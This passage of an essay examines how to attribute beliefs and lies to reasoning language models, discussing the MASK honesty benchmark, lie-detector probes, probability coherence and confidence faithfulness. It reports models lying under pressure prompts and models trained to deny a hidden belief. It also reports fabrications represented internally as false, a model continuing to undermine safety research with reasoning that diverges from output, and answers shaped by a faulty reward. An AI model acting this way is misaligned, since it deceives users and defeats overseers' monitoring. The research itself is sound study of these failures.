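| One third of runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third of runs | Yes | No | No |
| One third of runs | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every run is consistent, and the shares (2/3, 2/3 and 1/3) are coherent. But the majority answers are that there was a contract and the defendant broke it, yet the defendant is not liable. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes the same puzzle for a court with several judges. Lawyers call it the doctrinal paradox, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) credits it with starting the field of judgement aggregation, which studies how to combine yes-or-no votes on linked claims.

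The paradox can't arise here if each majority is larger than two thirds. Fewer than a third of runs then disagree with each majority answer, so at least one run must agree with all three. That run is consistent, so the three majority answers are too. With k linked questions, the same argument works if every majority is larger than 1 − 1/k, so for a long chain of questions it requires nearly all runs to agree on each one.

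This matters in practice because many developers sample several chains of thought and return the most common answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls this one of the simplest and most widely used ways to put extra computation into reasoning. A user who asked such a system the three contract questions separately could get three answers that no run would have given together. On the distribution view, the model is consistent because its credences fit together, and the contradiction comes from rounding each credence to a plain belief.

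### Contradiction inside one run

The end-of-chain view does count a contradiction within a single run as an inconsistency, because one believer then holds both claims. For example, the model might conclude that the constraint binds, never withdraw that, and later use a formula that is correct only if the constraint doesn't bind. If the model instead rechecks its work and changes its answer, it has only revised its belief. One of the less common patterns in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues comes closer to a real contradiction. The model gave identical reasoning for a question and its reversal but also gave the same yes-or-no answer to both, so in one of the two runs the answer contradicted the reasoning before it.

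Whether a run can keep its own answers consistent depends partly on what is in its context. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges. They measured incoherence with Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it allows no Dutch book, a set of bets at those odds that guarantees a profit. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the next, and 0.8167 to the two combined. Someone could buy bets on the two separate ranges for 0.7833 and sell a bet on the combined range for 0.8167. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps the difference.

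When Andrews and Sarkar asked about 14 linked ranges in separate sessions, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked. When they asked about all 14 in one query, the profit fell to about what rounding would produce. This fits the idea that a model's answers should be consistent within a single run, although the model may only have been checking that the numbers added up.

Variation between runs did not cause the incoherence across sessions. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same probability in all five repeats for 95% of the questions, and averaging the repeats reduced the guaranteed profit only slightly. So a model can give almost the same probabilities on every run and still have probabilities that conflict with each other. Conversely, answers that vary between runs at rates of 0.7 and 0.3 involve no such conflict. Irrelevant remarks also affected coherence. For example, telling the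 model that the user had drunk coffee that morning made its forecasts significantly less coherent.

Not every difference between sessions is an inconsistency, though. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for a batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role, because it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree across roles. Under this test, a model could forecast differently as a cautious adviser and as a gambler, but its forecasts within one role shouldn't change because of an irrelevant detail such as a cup of coffee.

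### How coherent current models are

Matta and colleagues tested answer frequencies directly, using a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model. They asked it questions that need two steps, such as naming an author's birthplace when given only the title of a book. They measured the model's confidence as the share of 16 runs that gave its most common answer, then supplied the answer to the first step. That should make the question easier, so they counted any drop in confidence as a violation of probability. Confidence dropped 31% of the time.

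This overstates the incoherence. With 16 runs, a model that gives its most common answer 70% of the time on each version would appear less confident on the easier one about four times in ten, just by chance. A fall in confidence can also be reasonable. If the model wrongly thinks that a famous French novelist wrote the book, it may be nearly sure that the answer is in France. Once it learns that the author is someone obscure, it should become less sure.

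Newer models usually follow simple rules of probability. *OptimismBench* (2026) includes 50 tests of whether a model ever rates "A and B" as more likely than A alone. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did, and the worst of the five did so 10% of the time.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, set a harder test for seven models, based on the law of total probability:

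P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

X is the event in question, and z is something the model has to infer. In one problem, X is the closure of a textile plant, and z is whether a newspaper that reported on the plant is careful or careless. On the evidence supplied, the newspaper is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these numbers in a separate call, then compared its direct estimate of closure with the figure its other answers implied. This comparison checks whether the answers are coherent, which they can be even if all of them are wrong.

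GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The other models had larger gaps, especially when the evidence used words such as "usually" instead of numbers and the event depended on several claims all being true.

Potash also separated unstable answers from inconsistent ones by asking some questions in three wordings. If the gap is positive in one wording and negative in another, it may average out to zero, and the model is only unstable. If the gap has the same sign and a similar size in all three, the model's judgements conflict. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had gaps of the same average size, which varied about equally between wordings. Most of GLM's gap averaged out, but Gemini's persisted, so asking again would not remove it. Potash asked each wording only once, so the variation between wordings also includes ordinary differences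 between runs.

More reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 16,900, yet DeepSeek had the larger gap. When a model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than about another, its answers were no more coherent.

Within every model, the answers with the largest gaps were the least accurate, with errors two to five times as large as those of coherent answers. An evaluator can therefore use the gap to find unreliable answers without knowing the truth. Whether to trust a direct estimate or the figure implied by the other answers depends on the model. When the gap was large, the implied figure was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

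## Which belief a lie must contradict

When a reasoning model gives a user a false answer, it may have made a mistake or told a lie, depending on what it believed. The wording can be the same in both cases. On a standard definition, which the philosopher James Mahon discussed in 2008, you lie if you make a statement you believe to be false and intend the other person to believe it.

A lie need not be false. If you think the last train has left and tell a rival that it is still to come, you have lied, even if the train is late and she catches it. Similarly, a run could conclude B but tell the user A because the user seems to want A, and A could turn out to be correct. Comparing a model's answers with the facts therefore shows how accurate the model is, not whether it lies.

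Researchers disagree about whether a lie requires an intent to deceive. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count as a lie any false statement that a model makes while believing it to be false, though they note that everyday usage normally requires the intent too. Leaving intent out makes lies easier to count, since a model's intentions are at least as hard to measure as its beliefs, but harder to distinguish from lines in a play.

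### Conscious judgement or deeper belief

A person's conscious judgement can differ from the belief that guides the rest of her behaviour, and philosophers dispute which of the two an insincere statement contradicts. Andreas Stokke argues in *Insincerity* (2014) that speech is insincere when what it communicates doesn't correspond to the speaker's conscious attitudes. Juliet, the professor, argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised when black students write good essays. By Stokke's standard she is sincere, because she consciously judges what she says to be true. If sincerity depends instead on the belief that guides the rest of her behaviour, her sincerity is in doubt. Hardly anyone would call Juliet a liar, which favours Stokke's view.

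Other cases are harder for his view. Suppose a salesman doubts that a car's brakes are safe, spends the drive to work talking himself out of the doubt, and then tells a customer that the brakes are fine. He consciously believes this when he says it, yet calling him honest seems too generous. Perhaps he deceived himself first and then sincerely passed on the mistake. If so, he is still to blame, and his statement need not contradict a hidden belief.

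In a reasoning model, the conscious judgement corresponds most closely to the conclusion a run reaches, and the deeper belief to whatever the weights dispose the model to conclude. Stokke's position therefore fits the end-of-chain view. The salesman's case resembles the runs where a note about a professor's opinion gradually pulled the reasoning towards a wrong answer. On the end-of-chain view, the model is sincere when it reasons its way to the professor's answer and then states it, even if it would usually have reached a different answer without the note.

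A definition of lying also has to cover degrees of belief. In *Lying and Certainty*, Neri Marsili (2018) proposes that a speaker is insincere if she thinks her statement is more likely to be false than true. By this standard, someone who says a shop is open is lying if she is only 30% sure that it is. If she is 70% sure, she may be overstating her confidence, but she isn't lying.

### Two runs that conclude B

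In two runs from the invented example, the model's reasoning concludes B. The model tells the user B in the first run, but in the second it tells the user A and means the user to accept it. The table applies Marsili's test to each view that assigns the model a degree of belief.

| View | Concludes B, says B | Concludes B, says A |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-chain | Sincere | A lie |
| Distribution | Insincere, because the model's credence in B is only 0.3 | Sincere, because its credence in A is 0.7 |
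| Prior-disposition | Sincere, by a narrow margin | Insincere, by a narrow margin |
| No-settled-belief | Not a lie, because there is no belief to contradict | Not a lie, for the same reason |

The end-of-chain view gives the verdicts most people would give, and the distribution view reverses them. Worse, the distribution view also implies that 30 of the 100 runs would assert something the model thinks is probably false, even with nothing pushing the model to deceive anyone.

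A defender of the distribution view could answer that a liar must be aware of her own belief, and that no run has access to the results of the other 99. By that standard the first run did not lie, but neither did the second, unless the defender grants that the second run's reasoning gave it a belief of its own. Someone who says that each chain of thought revises a shared starting credence can grant this, but will then agree with the end-of-chain view about which replies are lies.

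The prior-disposition view matches the table only because this model happens to lean towards B before it reasons. At a prior credence of 0.55 in B, Marsili's test would classify the replies of all 70 runs that concluded A and said A as insincere. But a student who reports a calculation that overturned her first guess is not lying.

The no-settled-belief view implies that the second run did not lie, which also seems wrong, since the run gave the user an answer it had rejected. Schwitzgebel's version can avoid this result, since the tendencies of a finished run might all agree for a while.

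So the end-of-chain view has the strongest case of the four for judging a single reply. It is also the hardest to build a general test on, because it needs the chain of thought. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *The MASK Benchmark* that some models' reasoning is censored or unavailable. They wanted a test that would work on any model, so they looked for the belief elsewhere.

### Asking again without the pressure

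MASK contains 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a proposition that researchers can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate it. The prompt might ask for a press statement that would read better with a false figure, or ask the model to finish a draft that already contains a falsehood. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that mention new evidence, since these could change what the model believes instead of tempting it to lie.

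The model then answers the question three times under neutral prompts. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two indirect questions about related details. Another language model converts every reply into a definite value, or into none if the reply is non-committal. The test records the neutral answer as the model's belief if the neutral answers agree, and records "no belief" if they conflict or the model doesn't know. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts a recorded belief.

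Requiring a model's answers to match before crediting it with a belief fits Ryle's point that a belief shows itself in many ways. It also provides a way to apply the view that a model has no settled belief when its answers vary. The threshold is five matching answers out of five, or three out of three.

Ren and colleagues checked their results against GPT-4o's own admissions. After the model had answered under pressure, they sent a follow-up message meant to remove the pressure, for example by taking it out of its role, and counted a reply that began "Answer: No" as an admission of lying. The replies matched the test's labels in 83.6% of cases where the test had found a clear lie or a clearly honest answer. This is decent support for the test on questions where the model has one stable answer.

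The follow-up would be less useful on a split question. After a model answers B and the chat service discards its reasoning, the model would have to work the problem out again. Unless its earlier answer sways it, it will conclude A 70% of the time and then wrongly say that it lied.

### Lies that sampling alone produces

The main test has a similar weakness, because it takes the belief from one set of runs and the statement from another. Suppose the pressure has no effect on the model, which answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time whatever the prompt, and suppose that all its answers are independent. With five neutral questions, the test records a belief in A with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.168, and the statement under pressure then contradicts it 30% of the time. It records a belief in B with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, which the statement contradicts 70% of the time. The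 total is:

0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.3⁵ × 0.7 ≈ 0.052

With only the three direct questions, the same sum is 0.122. The test would therefore classify about 5% or 12% of such cases as lies, although the model's behaviour did not change under pressure. The table repeats the calculation for other splits.

| Share of runs that answer A | Five questions: belief recorded | Five questions: called a lie | Three questions: belief recorded | Three questions: called a lie |
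|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6% | 3.1% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.70 | 17% | 5.2% | 37% | 12.2% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 5.9% | 73% | 7.4% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 3.9% | 86% | 4.3% |

The "no belief" category removes most of the evenly split cases, which reduces the number of answers wrongly counted as lies. It works less well for a model that gives one answer nine times out of ten, because such a model usually passes the five questions and then sometimes contradicts itself by chance.

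Two variants of the score make the problem bigger. Ren and colleagues also report results that exclude examples with no recorded belief. On 70/30 questions, the five-question test records a belief in 17% of cases and finds a lie in 5.2% of all cases, so a model that ignores the pressure completely would appear to lie in 31% of the cases that remain. The other variant runs the pressure prompt ten times and counts the model as lying if any reply contradicts the belief. A model that answers 70/30 will almost always give both answers in ten tries, so this rule would find a lie in about 17% of all such cases with five questions and 36% with three.

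An evaluator could relax the rule and count an answer as the belief if the model gives it in at least seven of ten neutral trials. On the 70/30 question, this would record a belief about two thirds of the time, but it would raise the share of false lies to 20%.

These figures all assume independent answers. The two indirect questions are worded differently, and a different question can bring out different information, as with Jack and apartment 23-H. If that makes the answers conflict more often, the test will record fewer beliefs and therefore fewer false lies.

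This probably doesn't affect MASK much, though it is hard to say without repeated runs. Its questions concern documented facts, on which a capable model rarely changes its answer. If the model's answers split 70/30 on one example in 20, sampling would add about 0.3 percentage points to the lying rate with five questions and 0.6 with three. The same procedure would be much less reliable on graduate economics or research mathematics, where answers change more often.

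The remedy is to compare two distributions instead of two answers. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, come close to this. They define a model's probability of hallucinating as 1 − P(truth), where P(truth) is the total probability it gives to correct answers, and its probability of lying as the same quantity when the prompt gives it a reason to lie:

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | intent to lie)

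They use the second term only for questions whose answer the model knows, where the first is small. In one experiment, they used questions that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got wrong less than 10% of the time when asked normally and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. After they switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the model made only about as many errors when told to lie as it did when asked normally.

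The gap between the two probabilities matters more on a split question than either one alone. Suppose A is true, and an incentive to say B raises the share of B answers from 30% to 80%. The probability of lying on Huan and colleagues' definition is then 0.8, but 0.3 of that was there before the incentive. At least five in eight of the B answers depend on the incentive, but the counts don't identify which ones. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' stated probabilities predict their decisions well, so an evaluator could instead ask such a model for a probability in neutral conditions, then apply Marsili's test to what it asserts under pressure.

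### Scores in 2025 and now

In the first MASK results, ten leading models of early 2025 lied on between 26.6% of examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2), with GPT-4o at 44.5%. With ten attempts at the same pressure prompt, the figure rose to 42.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 63.0% for GPT-4o. Some of that rise would occur in any model whose replies vary, because nine further attempts can only add lies.

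Current models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's figures, gives honesty rates for three 2026 models: 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5 but less often than the other models compared. Progress has been uneven. In September Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than Anthropic's other recent models and, in some circumstances, more willing to assert claims it knew to be false when a system prompt told it to.

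The honesty rate is the share of examples without a lie. It includes replies that dodge the question and examples with no recorded belief, so a model with a rate of 95% may have told the truth in fewer than 95% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the 2025 examples and was plainly honest in 47.6%. The remaining quarter were evasions, refusals or cases of no belief.

This way of scoring favours models that know little. A model that answers the neutral questions inconsistently has no recorded belief, so nothing it says can count as a lie. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, held the right belief on only 23% of the examples and lied on 13.1%, about half the rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it isn't plausible that it was the more honest of the two. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often. They concluded that models trained with more computation were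 more accurate but no more honest. When they left out the examples without a belief, the link between size and lying weakened, and on the ten-run version it disappeared.

Sampling noise matters more now that lying rates are between 5% and 11%. Wrongly counting a few in every hundred examples as lies could change which of two models ranks higher, though it would hardly have affected the earlier score of 63%.

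### The assistant and the part it plays

If a system prompt tells a model that it is a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer, it will deny that the Earth travels around the Sun. The astronomer would believe this denial, but the model's usual assistant character would not, so a definition of lying has to specify which character's belief a lie must contradict.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, choose the assistant. They call its opinion the model's default belief, meaning a stance that the assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. To establish it, they sampled five answers to each question at temperature 1 and discarded the questions on which the assistant's answer disagreed with the facts. Anything the model then asserts against its default belief counts as a lie, whatever part it is playing. Their reason is practical, since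 a user who reads a falsehood is exposed to the same risk whether or not the character believed it.

That is a sensible rule for a safety filter, but it uses the word "lie" too broadly. A user who asks a model to play a Ptolemaic astronomer has not been deceived when it does, and on Mahon's definition nobody lied to her. The case is different if a company sets the role without telling its customers. Beckmann and Butlin's suggestion that the believer is the machinery behind a character would make the astronomer sincere but wrong.

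The findings about detectors are the more useful part of this work for the split question. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight probes from earlier research on answers that three models had given in 15 such roles. Many of the probes failed, particularly when true and false answers appeared under the same role prompt. They had often learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in their training data, such as following instructions. For example, the researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then offered the right answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that detected instruction-following would score the wrong answer higher.

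Another was how likely the model was to give the answer. Developers train assistants to be truthful, so true answers are usually more likely, and a probe can score well on easy facts by measuring likelihood alone. On the 70/30 question, such a probe would tend to flag the 30 runs that ended in B, although the model had only reached its less common conclusion in those runs.

### Believing it in the same conversation

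Cooney and colleagues hold that a model lies only if it knows it is lying in the context where it makes the statement. They contrast this with earlier work that counts a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context. The looser standard gives an absurd result for a model that concludes A in 70 of 100 runs and B in the other 30. The model would be lying in all 100 runs, because each answer contradicts what it concluded in other runs.

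Under their standard, many of the false statements used to test lie detectors may not count as lies. Researchers train models to make these statements, but a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex with no belief either way. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said.

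Researchers trained 13 reasoning models to state a hidden belief in the chain of thought and deny it in the reply. One was trained to treat every user as a woman. Asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine forms. When the user asked whether it thought she was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, then told her it had no information about her gender. The model used the belief in the translation but denied it when asked directly, so the false reply is a very clear lie.

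They then tried four lie detectors, scoring each by balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies. Guessing scores 0.5. On models that were only prompted to lie, the detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the specially trained models, the three detectors that used activations or output probabilities fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth, a language model that read the chain of thought, still scored 0.82.

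That last figure overstates how well a reader can do, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because they selected models whose beliefs were visible in the reasoning. They describe a circularity in this kind of research. To show that a detector works, researchers need models that are definitely lying, but showing that a model is lying is already a kind of lie detection, so they can test detectors only on lies that some method can already find.

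### When the reply departs from the reasoning

An evaluator who can read the chain of thought can look for lies without estimating what the model believes across runs. She checks whether the reply agrees with what that run concluded. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, includes a similar rule that Claude's reasoning may be exploratory but should be continuous with the final reply and reflect the real reasons for it.

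This rule forbids a run from concluding B and telling the user A, but it allows a run to spend a page considering A before settling on B. All 100 runs of the invented example could follow the rule, with 70 users reading A and 30 reading B, and no run would have lied.

The UK AI Security Institute measured how often Opus 5's reasoning and output disagreed, in tests that Anthropic includes in its account of the model. The institute started the model partway through a task in which an AI agent had been undermining safety research, and recorded whether the model continued to undermine it.

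| Model | Rate of discrepancy between reasoning and output |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15.6% |

These rates come from one artificial kind of task, and the institute warns that all the models could tell its tests from real use when asked to. In one comparison, Opus 5 picked out the real data 95% of the time. A discrepancy is also not necessarily a lie, because a reply can leave out something important without stating anything the model rejected in its reasoning.

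Anthropic has a broader measure that it calls unfaithful thinking. A language model judge looks for behaviour in the reasoning that would importantly surprise someone who had seen only the reply. Across about 3,200 investigations, the judge found significantly less unfaithful thinking in Opus 5 than in Opus 4.8, but more reasoning that was hard to follow. The second result may explain part of the first, because the judge can't notice a contradiction in text that it doesn't understand.

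Reasoning text can also leave things out. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations at each token into a short English description. It applied the tool to transcripts, mainly from an early version of Opus 5, that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. In an expense-auditing task, the descriptions referred to a grader, although neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote had mentioned one. In other transcripts, the model's activations represented invented facts as fabrications as it wrote them.

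If the descriptions are right, those invented facts were lies in the strictest sense available, since the model represented each statement as false at the moment it made it. But the descriptions may well be wrong, because a translation tool can produce a plausible sentence that the activations don't support. A sample of flagged transcripts also can't show how common the behaviour is. Still, this kind of evidence could extend the end-of-chain view to runs whose written reasoning is missing or doesn't address the point.

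### A run that derives 24 and answers 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which the model's reply contradicted its reasoning, with no sign of intent to deceive. During training, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but kept writing 48. It repeatedly noticed and corrected the mistake, only to write 48 again, and eventually attributed the problem to demonic possession. In its final reply, it calculated S = 24 on one line and gave the area as 48 cm² on the next.

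Anthropic calls this answer thrashing. It often appeared on problems for which the training process had a wrong answer, and in this case training had rewarded the model for answering 48. Researchers traced the 48 back through the network to an internal feature that promotes saying "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, applied to the same text, described it as a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

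The reply seems to be a lie under Cooney and colleagues' definition, because the model had repeatedly judged during the run that 48 was wrong. It probably isn't a lie under Mahon's definition, because a model that meant to mislead would be unlikely to print the correct derivation directly above the false answer. The nearest human equivalent may be a slip of the tongue that the speaker hears, corrects and immediately makes again.

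The case is awkward for two of the four views. A state that favoured 48 existed before the reasoning began, but it looks more like a disposition to say 48 than a belief that the area is 48, because it seems to have pushed the model towards writing that number while its working kept arriving at a different one. A crude version of the prior-disposition view would still imply that the model believed the area was 48 all along and that its reply was sincere.

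The distribution view would also fail if continued training on the faulty reward made the model answer 48 in every run while each chain of thought still derived 24. On that view, its credence in 48 would be 1. MASK's procedure would fail in the same way. The model would answer 48 to every neutral question, so the test would record 48 as its belief and count a reply of 24 under pressure as a lie.

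Anthropic did not see this behaviour in ordinary pilot use and does not expect much of it outside training. It is still a useful warning for evaluators because, in this case, how often the model gave an answer reflected what it had learned to write from an erroneous reward.

### Does reasoning make a model more honest?

If reasoning can lead a model to reject a lie it would otherwise have told, forced answers will make the model look less honest than it is. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model recommends either owning up or keeping quiet. The researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two options when it had to choose at once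 with those it gave after reasoning for a set number of sentences, from 1 to 64.

When the models had to choose immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. This held for six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families and for Gemini 3 Flash. By contrast, according to earlier research that Yuan and colleagues cite, people tend to become less honest when they have time to think.

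This study doesn't measure lying as Mahon defines it. A model that recommends keeping quiet about the praise is giving advice, which may be sincere, and keeping quiet isn't an assertion. The experiment does show that the model's readiness to favour deception differs before and after reasoning, so a verdict on its honesty depends on when an evaluator measures it. Users of a reasoning model receive the answer it gives after reasoning, so that seems the right one to judge.

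Yuan and colleagues doubt that the models were finding better arguments for honesty. They gave Gemini 3 Flash a balanced set of reasoning texts by Gemma 27B, each cut off just before it revealed the decision, and asked it to predict that decision. Its predictions were correct for about 97% of the texts that ended in honesty and about 53% of those that ended in deception. The researchers describe the second figure as no better than chance, and conclude that the reasoning does not reliably predict the decision.

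That understates how informative the reasoning is. The rater caught roughly half of the deceptive endings. If it had been guessing, it would also have predicted deception for about half of the honest texts, but it did so for only 3%. On a balanced set, its predictions of deception were therefore right about 95% of the time. Many of the deceptive endings it missed followed what read like an even-handed list of pros and cons. An evaluator reading the chain of thought to catch lies could usually trust a prediction of deception, at least where deceptive endings are as common as honest ones, but a prediction of honesty would be much weaker evidence.

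Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that deceptive answers are less stable. They sampled five chains of thought for each dilemma at temperature 1. When the first recommended deception, the others often recommended honesty, and changes in the opposite direction were much rarer. Rewording the dilemma or adding noise to the activations had the same lopsided effect. They picture honesty as a large region of the model's internal states and deception as a set of small ones, which a long chain of thought is likely to leave. Part of this asymmetry could arise because the models usually prefer honesty. If a model chooses honesty in 80% of runs on a dilemma, a deceptive first answer will flip on resampling 80% of the time and an honest one 20% of the time, even without any special geometry. Their other measurements are harder to explain this way. For example, even in chains that ended in deception,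 the stretches favouring deception were shorter than those favouring honesty.

An evaluator who resamples a deceptive reply will often get an honest one. On the end-of-chain view, the first reply is still a lie if that run concluded one thing and told its user another, because the honest replies come from other runs. On this view, she would be wrong to dismiss such a reply as a fluke, though she could reasonably dismiss an arithmetic slip that way.

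## How confident a model should say it is when its answers vary

In the invented example, a model that concludes B in one run and tells the user "The answer is B" hasn't lied, at least on the end-of-chain view. But 70 of the 100 runs gave the answer A, and the user can't tell that from the reply. Whether the model should have sounded less sure in that run depends on what it believed.

On the end-of-chain view, a run that answers B should report the confidence its own reasoning supports. That might be 90% if it checked the decisive step in two different ways, or 55% if it chose between two readings of the question without much reason. On the distribution view, its credence in B is 0.3, so it would have to say "The answer is B, but it's probably A", and a sensible model would answer A instead. On the prior-disposition view, it should report a slight lean towards B, as though it had never reasoned,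 which is hard to justify to a user who wanted the reasoning. On the no-settled-belief view, it should say that it could have argued for either answer. That might help the user most, but the run can say so only if it can tell that runs split on this question.

### Calibration and faithfulness

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Stated confidence is faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty, whether or not its answers are correct.

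Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the spread of its answers across runs measures its uncertainty. On 50 questions it gives the same answer in every run, and 40 of those answers are right. On the other 50 it gives each of two answers half the time, and one of the two is right, so overall it is right 65% of the time. If it says "I'm 65% sure" after every answer, it is calibrated but unfaithful, because it sounds doubtful about answers it never changes and too sure of answers it changes half the time. If it says "I'm certain" on the first 50 questions and "I'm 50% sure" on the rest, it is faithful but overconfident, because only 80% of the answers it calls certain are right.

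Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that developers should aim for faithfulness, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They prefer hedging to refusing because models are poor at telling which of their answers are wrong, so a model that refuses whenever it is unsure also withholds right answers it could have given with a hedge. In a simulation with a typical confidence signal, such a model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

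### Measuring faithfulness

The usual measure comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* For a reply that makes n assertions, the score is:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dec(Aᵢ) − conf(Aᵢ)|

Here dec(Aᵢ) is the decisiveness of assertion i, the probability a reader would assign it from the wording alone. conf(Aᵢ) is the model's confidence in the assertion, which the researchers estimated by sampling 20 more answers to the question and taking the share that did not contradict it. The measure therefore assumes the distribution view. A run that answers B without hedging has decisiveness 1 and confidence 0.3, so it scores 0.3. A run that answers A without hedging scores 0.7, and one that answers "I'm about 30% sure it's B" scores 1.

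A simple average of these scores would overrate a model that is rarely unsure, so the researchers averaged the scores within each level of confidence and then across the levels. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5 by this measure, because its score on each question equals its confidence, and the levels run evenly from 0 to 1. On two sets of factual questions, the Gemini and GPT models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, and none of them hedged. When the prompt asked them to express doubt, the best score rose to 0.70, but the hedges matched the models' confidence only weakly.

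In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Gani, Meskin and colleagues adapted the measure to reasoning models by scoring the steps of a chain of thought. They estimated confidence in three ways: from the model's hidden states, from its token probabilities, and by resampling each step ten times from the text before it. The scores were generally between 0.64 and 0.78, but the formula had been modified, so they don't show that reasoning models do better than the older ones. Prompts that had helped ordinary models in *MetaFaith* (2025) made almost no difference.

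They also compared two small models with versions fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its confidence, as read from hidden states, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The fine-tuned model hesitated more in its writing but was no less sure, so phrases such as "wait, let me check" are poor evidence that the model is unsure during a run.

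The three estimates often disagreed about the same chain. Across whole chains, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities but only 0.10 with confidence estimated from resampling. Whether a model sounds too sure therefore depends heavily on which estimate we treat as its real confidence. None of the three measures how often complete runs agree on the final answer, because even resampling starts from what the run has already written.

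### Can one run know what the others would answer?

Yona, Geva and Matias think faithfulness is achievable in principle because everything it requires is inside the model. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.6, it only has to detect that probability and express it in words, and it doesn't need to know whether the answer is true. That is plausible for a one-token answer, whose probability the network has just computed. But a reasoning model's 30% rate for B is a sum over all the chains of thought it might have written, and no run computes that sum. The weights determine the rate, but the model can have the weights without knowing the rate, just as a player can know the rules of a card game without knowing the odds of winning.

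A model might still be able to estimate the rate within a single run. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked models to describe in one reply all the answers they might give to a factual question, and how likely each was. To score a description, they hid a word in a newly sampled answer and had a second model guess it, once using the description and once using 50 sampled answers. A description scored higher the closer the two sets of guesses were.

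Four reasoning models did no better at this than if they had given only their most likely answer. Showing each model 10 or 20 of its own sampled answers and asking it to summarise them worked better for all four. Qwen2.5 72B, an ordinary model prompted to think step by step, often overstated its uncertainty. On 36% of the questions, it listed several possible answers even though its samples all agreed.

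Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Me, Myself, and π*. They had models reason through each of 196 two-option ethical dilemmas ten times to estimate how often the models chose each option. Then they turned reasoning off and asked the models to predict what they would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. In the invented example, a model with this ability might answer B when forced to answer immediately but predict that it would choose A after reasoning. Across the benchmark's tasks, models also predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it.

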